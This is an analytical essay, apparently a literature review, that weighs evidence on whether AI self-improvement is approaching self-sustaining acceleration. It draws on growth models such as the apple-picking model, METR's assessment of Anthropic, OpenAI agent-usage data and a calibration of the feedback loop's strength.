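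This comparison assumes that all 100 agents received a grade, that the grades were independent draws from one distribution and that the starting agent was a typical draw. None of this is quite true of AIDE². Bugs kept Srikanth and colleagues from grading some proposals, but this hardly matters, because 80 valid draws would still give 4.0 new bests on average. The starting agent was deliberately simple, so the first few rewrites probably had a lower score to beat than a typical draw would have set.

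The most important difference is that each rewrite edited the best agent so far. If rewrites kept all of their parent's quality and varied randomly around it, the chance of a new best would stay the same throughout the run. Seven successes in 99 attempts, about one in 14, are also consistent with this constant chance. Developers could distinguish the two explanations by spending the same budget on fresh rewrites of the original agent and comparing the results.

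### Noise that raises the bar

Random error in the grades can flatten a curve even when real improvements are still available. Suppose 100 rewrites are all as good as the original agent, and grading errors have a standard deviation of one point. The best recorded grade will be about 2.5 points too high, so the curve will rise quickly and then level off even though the agent has not improved.

The lucky grade then becomes the threshold that later rewrites must pass. A rewrite that really is one point better has about a 7 percent chance of passing it, so the loop rejects most real improvements of that size.

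Developers can reduce the problem by grading the current best agent again alongside each challenger. In the example, the better rewrite would then win 76 percent of the time. But an equally good rewrite would win half the time, so developers would still need repeated grades or a minimum margin of victory.

The final AIDE² agent penalises solutions that score far from the median of the top candidates, to guard against lucky scores. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agent's decisions and found that the penalty had never changed which solution the agent chose, because it left the candidates in the same order.

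### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, attribute the flattening to the limits of the agent. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an agent can reach only a share λ of them, the low ones. The agent picks faster for the same money. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are their picking rates, the share of apples left is

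λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 60 percent of the apples, and that each $1,000 buys a picking rate of 0.5 from the agent or 0.1 from people. Working alone, the agent picks 38 percent of the apples with the first $2,000, then 14, 5, 2 and 0.7 percent with the next four amounts of $2,000. A company that wants the most apples for its money should switch to people after spending about $3,600, when another dollar buys as many apples from people as from the agent.

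If the agent and the people work separately on identical trees, they draw level at about $9,000 each, the agent's expenditure horizon, when each has picked 59 percent of the apples. With another $9,000 each, the people pick a further 24 percent of the apples and the agent picks less than 1 percent.

Cunningham and Shetty's examples come from early 2026. Over two days, an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by about 11 percent. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two contributions made with AI each saved about 1 percent of the training time, while Muon, a training method that people developed, had saved 21 percent. Cunningham and Shetty's loose estimates of how much professional work an agent could match before it got stuck ranged from a week to a month.

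Their model implies that such estimates go out of date with each new generation of AI. In the example, anyone extrapolating from the first five batches of spending would expect the sixth to pick about 0.3 percent of the apples. If a new agent can reach 80 percent of the tree instead of 60, its first $2,000 picks 13 percent, about 50 times as much. The earlier curve contains no information about this jump, because the jump depends on apples the old agent could not reach.

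### When the picker grows

In a second version of the model, the agents work on AI research, so the apples they pick make the next agent taller. Each generation picks every apple within its reach. The next generation's reach is

λ_next = b · (a − ā)

where a is the total number of apples picked so far by people and agents, ā is the number needed before the first useful agent exists, and b is how much reach each further apple adds. Cunningham and Shetty find that the process sustains itself if

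f(λ) · b > 1

where f(λ) is the density of apples at the agent's current height. If b is 1.25 and the density is 1, an extra centimetre of reach yields enough apples to add 1.25 centimetres to the next agent. If the density at that height is only 0.6, it adds 0.75 centimetres and the growth dies out.

Every generation in this model uses up all its apples, whether the overall process is explosive or about to stop, so running out within a generation does not indicate which of the two is happening.

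The condition is exact only if people have left all the higher apples on the tree. If they have already picked half of them, each extra centimetre of reach yields half as many new apples, so by the model's equations the density would have to be twice as high to meet the condition. The earlier human work also means the agent starts out taller, which helps start the process but leaves fewer apples to sustain it.

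Cunningham and Shetty call the model a proof of concept. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and gives the tree a fixed number of apples. Real discoveries often make other improvements possible, so a human breakthrough could give a stalled agent new work without any change in the agent.

### Whether the curve flattens on other axes

The apple model also shows why anyone who fits a curve to AI progress has to justify the axes first. People working alone pick 9.5 percent of the apples with their first $1,000, 8.6 percent with the next and 7.8 percent with the third. Their gains fall as a share of all the apples, but each $1,000 removes the same 9.5 percent of the apples that remain, so their progress is steady when measured as a proportional reduction.

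Cunningham and Shetty convert apples into a level of technology to connect their model to Jones's equation. On that scale, technology grows as spending to the power 1/β. If β is 0.8, the exponent is 1.25 and each extra dollar spent on people adds more technology than the last. The same work has falling, constant or rising returns, depending on what the vertical axis measures.

The agent's plateau is different because it appears on all three scales. The agent can never pick more than 60 percent of the apples, which corresponds to a fixed maximum level of technology. Changing the scale can turn a slowdown into steady progress or acceleration, but it cannot remove a limit below the top of the scale. A run that has stopped improving is therefore better evidence of a limit than one whose gains are shrinking.

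### Frozen models and growing harnesses

The language model stays the same in most self-improvement experiments. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ask whether this guarantees that progress will level off. They start from a simple sum. If quality starts at V₀ and can never exceed B, the gains η from successive rounds must satisfy

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

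If quality has a ceiling, the gains must shrink towards zero, because quality would rise without limit if every round added at least some fixed amount. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this the stationarity dichotomy: progress levels off while the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep going only if that set keeps growing.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues verified the algebra with the proof checker Lean, but it supports a weaker claim than the word "dichotomy" suggests. Gains can grow for a long time below a ceiling, as when gains of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 points add up to only 63 out of a possible 100. Gains can also shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit, as in the series 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. They say that a harness whose reach expands while its gains shrink still levels off. Its pace does, but its total improvement could still be unlimited.

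Applying the result to a frozen model requires two assumptions. The first is that a system can rewrite its harness to enlarge the set of changes it can reach. An agent might write a script for running tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. The second is that the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, set a maximum quality that no harness the model builds can exceed. If both hold, a frozen model must eventually reach a ceiling, but its progress could accelerate on the way.

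The first assumption would fail if better harnesses only helped a model reach the same solutions sooner. The second would fail if quality had no maximum, which might be true of open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. The ceiling also stops applying if the system can retrain its model or switch to a newer one. This limits how far the result applies to AI companies, where an agent with frozen weights may be helping to train its successor.

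Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs. On a scale where 1 means passing every test, the stronger model, Sonnet, improved its average best score by 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. Part of this decline comes from the averaging, because solved bugs could not improve but still counted as zero gains, and the bugs that remained were harder.

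The number of Sonnet attempts that could still improve fell from 113 to 49 out of 275. If those counts cover the same runs as the average gains, the gain per unfinished attempt fell by a little more than half, from about 0.38 to 0.16. By comparison, the published average fell by more than four-fifths.

The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the number of lines changed tended to fall as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools had the same pattern. People often make large changes first and then polish them, so a decline within a session doesn't show that software is approaching its limits.

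### Telling the causes apart

Each cause would produce a different response when developers change one part of the set-up. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, a test of the harness that keeps the model fixed and adds abilities in steps. The agent would start without tools, then gain the ability to run tests, to search code and finally to write tools it keeps for later rounds. At each step, researchers would count the tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the count stayed flat, the new abilities would not have expanded the range of tasks the agent can solve.

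The table adds comparable tests for the other causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws | Shuffle the order of the candidates | New bests are equally common in the shuffled order |
| Noisy grades | Grade all the past bests again on fresh tasks | Much of the recorded gain disappears |
| A ceiling on the score | Grade the same agents on harder tasks | Later versions pull ahead again |
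| A search stuck on one approach | Start the same improver from a different design | It passes the old plateau |
| A limited harness | Add tools but keep the model | The agent solves tasks it never solved before |
| A limited model | Give a stronger model the same code and budget | Gains resume |

Several causes can act at once. For example, a stronger model would also make better random proposals, so gains could resume even if the old model had not yet found all the improvements it could. To conclude that it had, researchers would first have to check that it gained little from a large extra budget.

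Srikanth and colleagues describe a search that can get stuck on one approach. Their initial agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, and on one task nearly everything it produced descended from a single draft. The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as an aggressive rewrite or a simple, robust design. Every five steps, it also tries to improve its best solution with a different strategy. It can therefore leave an approach that has stopped producing gains without losing its progress.

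### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, extends the argument about diminishing returns from single runs to AI research as a whole. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly but sees no evidence that a sudden explosion is coming soon. He estimates that the feedback from AI to its own improvement would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

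If the threshold is one, this puts the strength of the current loop between 0.1 and 0.2. An outside improvement of 10 points would then lead to further gains of 1 to 2 points, followed by much smaller ones, for a total of about 11 to 12.5. AI would make a real contribution to its own progress, but people and new computers would still supply most of it.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that measured progress has not accelerated, and that keeping the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He also suggests that companies may need better AI just to keep that pace. AI could then take over a growing share of research without any visible acceleration, if its contribution only offset the rising difficulty.

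A loop that needs exponentially more resources can still be above the threshold, as the accelerating example based on Jones's equation shows. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on his estimate of the loop's strength, and other estimates are quite different. In the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, productivity rises 9 percent per index point and the threshold is 15 percent, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to reach it.

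Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, reaches the opposite conclusion about fully automated research, but that conclusion is compatible with a weak loop today. Suppose r is 1.25, but a one percent gain in efficiency currently adds only 0.12 percent to research effort because people still do most of the work. The loop's strength is then 0.15, within Naam's range. If full automation raised that 0.12 percent to 1 percent, the loop's strength would rise to 1.25 even though research was no easier.

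Naam doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would become explosive, so pointing to future automation does not fully answer him. A shortage of computing power for experiments could keep the return per cycle below one even if AI did all the labour. But the strength of a partly automated loop is only indirect evidence about a fully automated one.

The objection about axes also applies to Naam's argument, which at one point goes from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's time horizons. Equal gains on either scale may not correspond to equal gains in AI's usefulness for research, and estimating the loop's strength requires a scale on which they do. This objection applies equally to optimistic and pessimistic curves. Naam himself says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

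The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader whose daily work with AI showed no sign of such rapid change. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His forecast depends on what later models can do, so a modest effect from current ones is limited evidence against it.

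The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, wrote in an introduction that the case rests on many assumptions and that only time will settle it. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) later questioned whether AI safety debates should focus on an explosion at all. He had already noted in his introduction that AI could become far more capable than people without an intelligence explosion. That possibility is a good reason not to treat Naam's conclusion as reassurance about safety, but it doesn't affect Naam's estimate of the loop's strength.

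### From one run to the next generation

Falling gains are most useful for deciding whether to continue the run in which they occur. Even for that decision, a flat stretch is weak evidence that no improvements remain. If proposals are random draws and the 50th is the best so far, there is an even chance that none of the next 50 will beat it. Developers can still reasonably stop, because another improvement may not be worth 50 more attempts.

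How well falling gains within a run predict the next generation of AI's progress depends on why they fell. If the old model had run out of improvements it could find, a better model may start with large gains. But if the product is close to a physical or mathematical limit, every model that tries to improve it will face the same limit. Developers can test which is true by giving the finished product to a stronger model. If that model also fails to improve it, that is much better evidence than the falling gains alone that little room for improvement remains.

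The total gain from each generation matters more for self-improvement than the shape of the curve within a run. Suppose three successive generations of agents each make half their progress in the first tenth of a run and then slow down. Their total gains might be 10, 12 and 15 percent, or 10, 6 and 3 percent. Both sets of curves have the same shape, but only the first series meets Cunningham and Shetty's condition for self-sustaining progress, which is that each generation, without human input, improves the next by more than it was improved itself.

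Even if the total gain rises with each generation, growth may not accelerate in calendar time, because it also depends on how long each generation takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as neglected. If the generations that gained 10, 12 and 15 percent took 6, 12 and 24 months, the annual growth rate would fall from 21 percent to 12 and then 7 percent.

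## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies are the only places where each generation of models helps build the next, so their records could show whether the gain per generation is rising. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on the code their staff write, the agents they run and how fast their models improve, and METR has examined some of Anthropic's private data. Most of these figures measure speed or effort. Estimating a return from them requires a mathematical model, and Cunningham and colleagues have made the most complete attempt at such an estimate.

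### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

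The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

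METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but thought factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

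Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question. The 80 percent figure depends on METR's judgement far more than the 1.9 figure does.

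In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a private version that the true factor might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A doubling has no special status in growth models, though it may be a sensible trigger for precautions.

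### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same one-off benefit of training models to reason, arriving later.

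This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models. It would also mean that the period before October 2025 was an unusually slow baseline, a possibility METR mentions. But METR had seen internal evidence about what AI contributed, whereas nostalgebraist had only the public scores.

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute, because a larger model can raise the index once without changing how fast it rises afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, and found that the data fitted quite well if the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump alone could explain the scores of the public models but not those of the newer internal ones. There is some acceleration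 either way, but less if the jump at Mythos accounts for part of the rise.

Computing power for experiments is a third possible cause. METR's statement about compute concerns training, whereas Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers the computers that researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more experiments, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them. Tadepalli assumes that software progress is proportional to

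labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the researchers' output and the company doubles their computing power to match, progress doubles, whereas AI alone would have raised it by only 46 percent. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra computing power is counted. A company may buy more computing power because AI has improved, but a test for explosive improvement has to hold those purchases fixed unless it also models where the money comes from.

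### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, who had used agents only modestly at the start of the year, was now using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The top tenth used more than $7,000.

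Spending and running time are measures of effort. The rise in spending indicates that researchers find agents increasingly useful or have larger budgets, but the return per dollar rises only if research output grows faster than spending. Running time is an equally poor measure of output, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full day to OpenAI's count.

Success rates are more informative. From January to July, the agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI judged by how long a person would need for the task. An AI classifier graded the results, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before the September post, a person still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

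Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so a success rate can rise because the agents improved or because people learned what to ask of them. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person only partly corrects for this. The figures also don't measure how much a completed task helps improve a model. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, so people still did most of the work of deciding what to research.

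Among OpenAI researchers who run experiments, the average number of experiments per person reached a record in August. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which could explain part of the increase. It expects researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

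### Lines of code and reported productivity

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount per engineer had been steady from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

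Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure nevertheless implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. If research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power 0.4, and all other work is unchanged, eight times as much code would produce 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much research. Kwa's conclusion assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, which is doubtful because a model can easily produce thousands of lines. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

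Surveys give a similar range. In the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers more broadly and found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. By these estimates, the gain grew 54 percent in the first year and would grow 25 percent in the second.

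People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic, it gave little weight to the company's staff survey because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. The fourfold figure still matters because Cunningham and colleagues use it as an input to their calibration.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Unlike surveys and code counts, which concern the people who build models, pretraining loss measures the models themselves. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a form of this loss, for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code.

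Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of training compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

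That does not make research seven times as productive. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research in one model and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. The delayed progress would look like a sudden acceleration even if AI had contributed nothing. The theory is unproven, but it fits the earlier data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

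The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures do not correct for this. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

Broader indexes of ability, including Epoch's, show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, but a model solving a hard problem may write thousands of pieces and correct itself along the way. Better prediction therefore need not improve problem-solving by the same amount.

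Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Calculating a return on self-improvement would also require knowing how many people and computers each reduction in loss took, and how much each reduction speeds up later research.

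### Where the 15 percent threshold comes from

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to connect better models to faster research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, a rearrangement of the summed elasticities described earlier, is

r · u · k > 1

Here r is the return to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and k is the number of points a model gains when training becomes e times as efficient, where e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.7). Using e makes k an elasticity if capability is defined as the exponential of the index.

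They take r to be about one because an earlier study found that pretraining efficiency roughly tripled each year, and staff and chips also grew about threefold. The relationship between training compute and index scores across many models gives a k of 6.5, so the threshold for u is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

They had almost no direct evidence on u. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. If AI gave researchers no net benefit at the start of that period and a fourfold benefit at the end, each point multiplied productivity by the sixteenth root of four, or 1.09, which is a 9 percent gain. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required about a twelvefold benefit.

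With these figures, the product of the three terms, which is the strength of the loop, is 0.56.

### Testing the inputs

Each input could be wrong by enough to matter. Each row of the table shows the loop's strength when only the inputs named in that row are changed.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- |
| Original calibration | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
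| AI doubled researchers' productivity | 0.28 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 in research effort | 0.31 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, and labour has a weight of 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Productivity rose from 1.5-fold to fourfold over the last eight points | 0.80 |

The tenfold growth rate comes from a 2026 estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that covers every stage of training. That rate would raise r to 2.1 and put the loop above the threshold. The lower rate, 2.5-fold, comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on pretraining at the largest scale.

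But r and k cannot vary independently, because combined with the growth in training compute, they must match the pace at which models improved. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency had also grown tenfold a year, a k of 6.5 would mean a gain of about 25 points a year. According to dprkay, the recent trend in METR's chart is 29 points a year, so the trend before October 2025 was only about 15. Matching that earlier pace with tenfold growth in efficiency requires a k of about 4, which brings the loop back down to 0.73.

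The figure of 6.5 may also be too high because newer models tend to have both more training compute and better algorithms. Unless the analysis separates the two, it will attribute to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as an equal increase in compute, which may not hold for scale-dependent algorithms like those Gundlach and colleagues studied.

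The estimate of u could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold benefit is very likely too high. That figure comes from a survey in the system card for Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gain in capability is measured up to Opus 4.8, so the two may describe different models. The fourfold figure also covers only labour, which is just one input to research. If labour has the weight of 0.55 that Tadepalli uses, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5 percent per point.

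However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. If the first eight points raised productivity to 1.5 times its starting level and the next eight raised it to four times the starting level, the later return was 13 percent per point. The loop could therefore be close to the threshold now even if its average strength since 2025 was well below it. Cunningham and colleagues say, less precisely, that the return has probably been increasing.

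They also give a formula for estimating u without asking anyone how productive they feel:

u = γ · S

S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI for research. The exponent γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one, and older studies put it between 0.15 and 0.3 on this scale. At the upper value, u reaches 15 percent only if S is about half, while at the lower value even spending the whole research budget on running AI would not quite be enough.

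This share appears to be rising at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July statement from the company that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. At $600 a day, the median researcher would use about $150,000 of AI over 250 working days. But list prices exceed what OpenAI pays to run its own models, and its budget also includes heavy spending on experiments. Outsiders cannot calculate S without knowing the total.

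### A doubling of speed below the threshold

METR's later estimate is that Anthropic is already improving its models twice as fast, mostly thanks to AI. This seems at first to contradict the calibration, in which the loop is only half as strong as it needs to be.

The company's outside inputs keep growing. Suppose that, without help from AI, growth in staff and research computing would triple efficiency every year, while training compute grows 4.5-fold. With k at 6.5, the index rises by about 17 points a year. With feedback at a strength of 0.56, better models increase research effort, so efficiency improves faster, but research also gets harder faster. The two effects eventually balance at about 39 points a year, 2.3 times the original pace.

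If researchers do not duplicate one another's work, the pace would reach about 1.8 times the original after one year, close to METR's 1.9. A loop with a strength of only 0.31 would eventually settle at about 1.4 times the original pace. METR's result is thus roughly what one would predict from Cunningham and colleagues' inputs for a company below the threshold. It is evidence of substantial feedback, but it could occur without self-sustaining acceleration.

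If staff and computing power stopped growing, progress would slow down again below the threshold but continue to accelerate above it. No company has tried this for long enough, so the best available sign would be an index that keeps speeding up year after year while the growth of staff and computing power stays constant. One year of faster progress is not enough to show whether the pace will settle at a higher level or keep rising.

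Updating the calibration with the new, faster growth of efficiency but the old growth of research effort would also be a mistake. It would raise r and lower the threshold, but much of the faster progress may come from AI labour that the old measure of effort leaves out, so the calculation would count AI's contribution twice, once as a higher return to research and again as u. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their shortcut for r works only while efficiency grows at a roughly constant rate, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests that this may no longer be true.

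The new evidence therefore makes a weak loop less plausible but does not settle whether the loop is above or below the threshold. The strongest reason to raise the estimate is that researchers have handed much more work to agents since the surveys behind the 9 percent figure. The strongest reason for caution is that computing power and reasoning training could explain much of the acceleration.

### What companies could publish

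Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would narrow these ranges. They ask companies for:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, including compute used after pretraining, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales;
- the number of research staff, divided by seniority and between researchers and engineers;
- spending over time on experiments, on running AI for research and on research as a whole, with a price index suited to AI research;
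- randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises productivity, and the share of technical advances that AI produces;
- the performance of agents, people and mixed teams on real problems in training language models at different levels of spending, with staff interviews about where AI still falls short;
- revenue, and how the cost of raising money changes when models improve.

Companies could also run an experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, randomly assigning each team a number of staff as well as a computing budget. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of the human teams. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

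Randomised trials of productivity are especially valuable because u is the least certain of the three inputs. A company could give randomly chosen teams a new model a few weeks before the others and compare how much research each group completes. The trial would have to measure finished research, since lines of code and hours saved have the weaknesses described earlier.

Some of the other data already exist. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, along with its headcount and training compute, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish those estimates. OpenAI has published how much AI its median researcher uses, but not what share of its research budget that represents.
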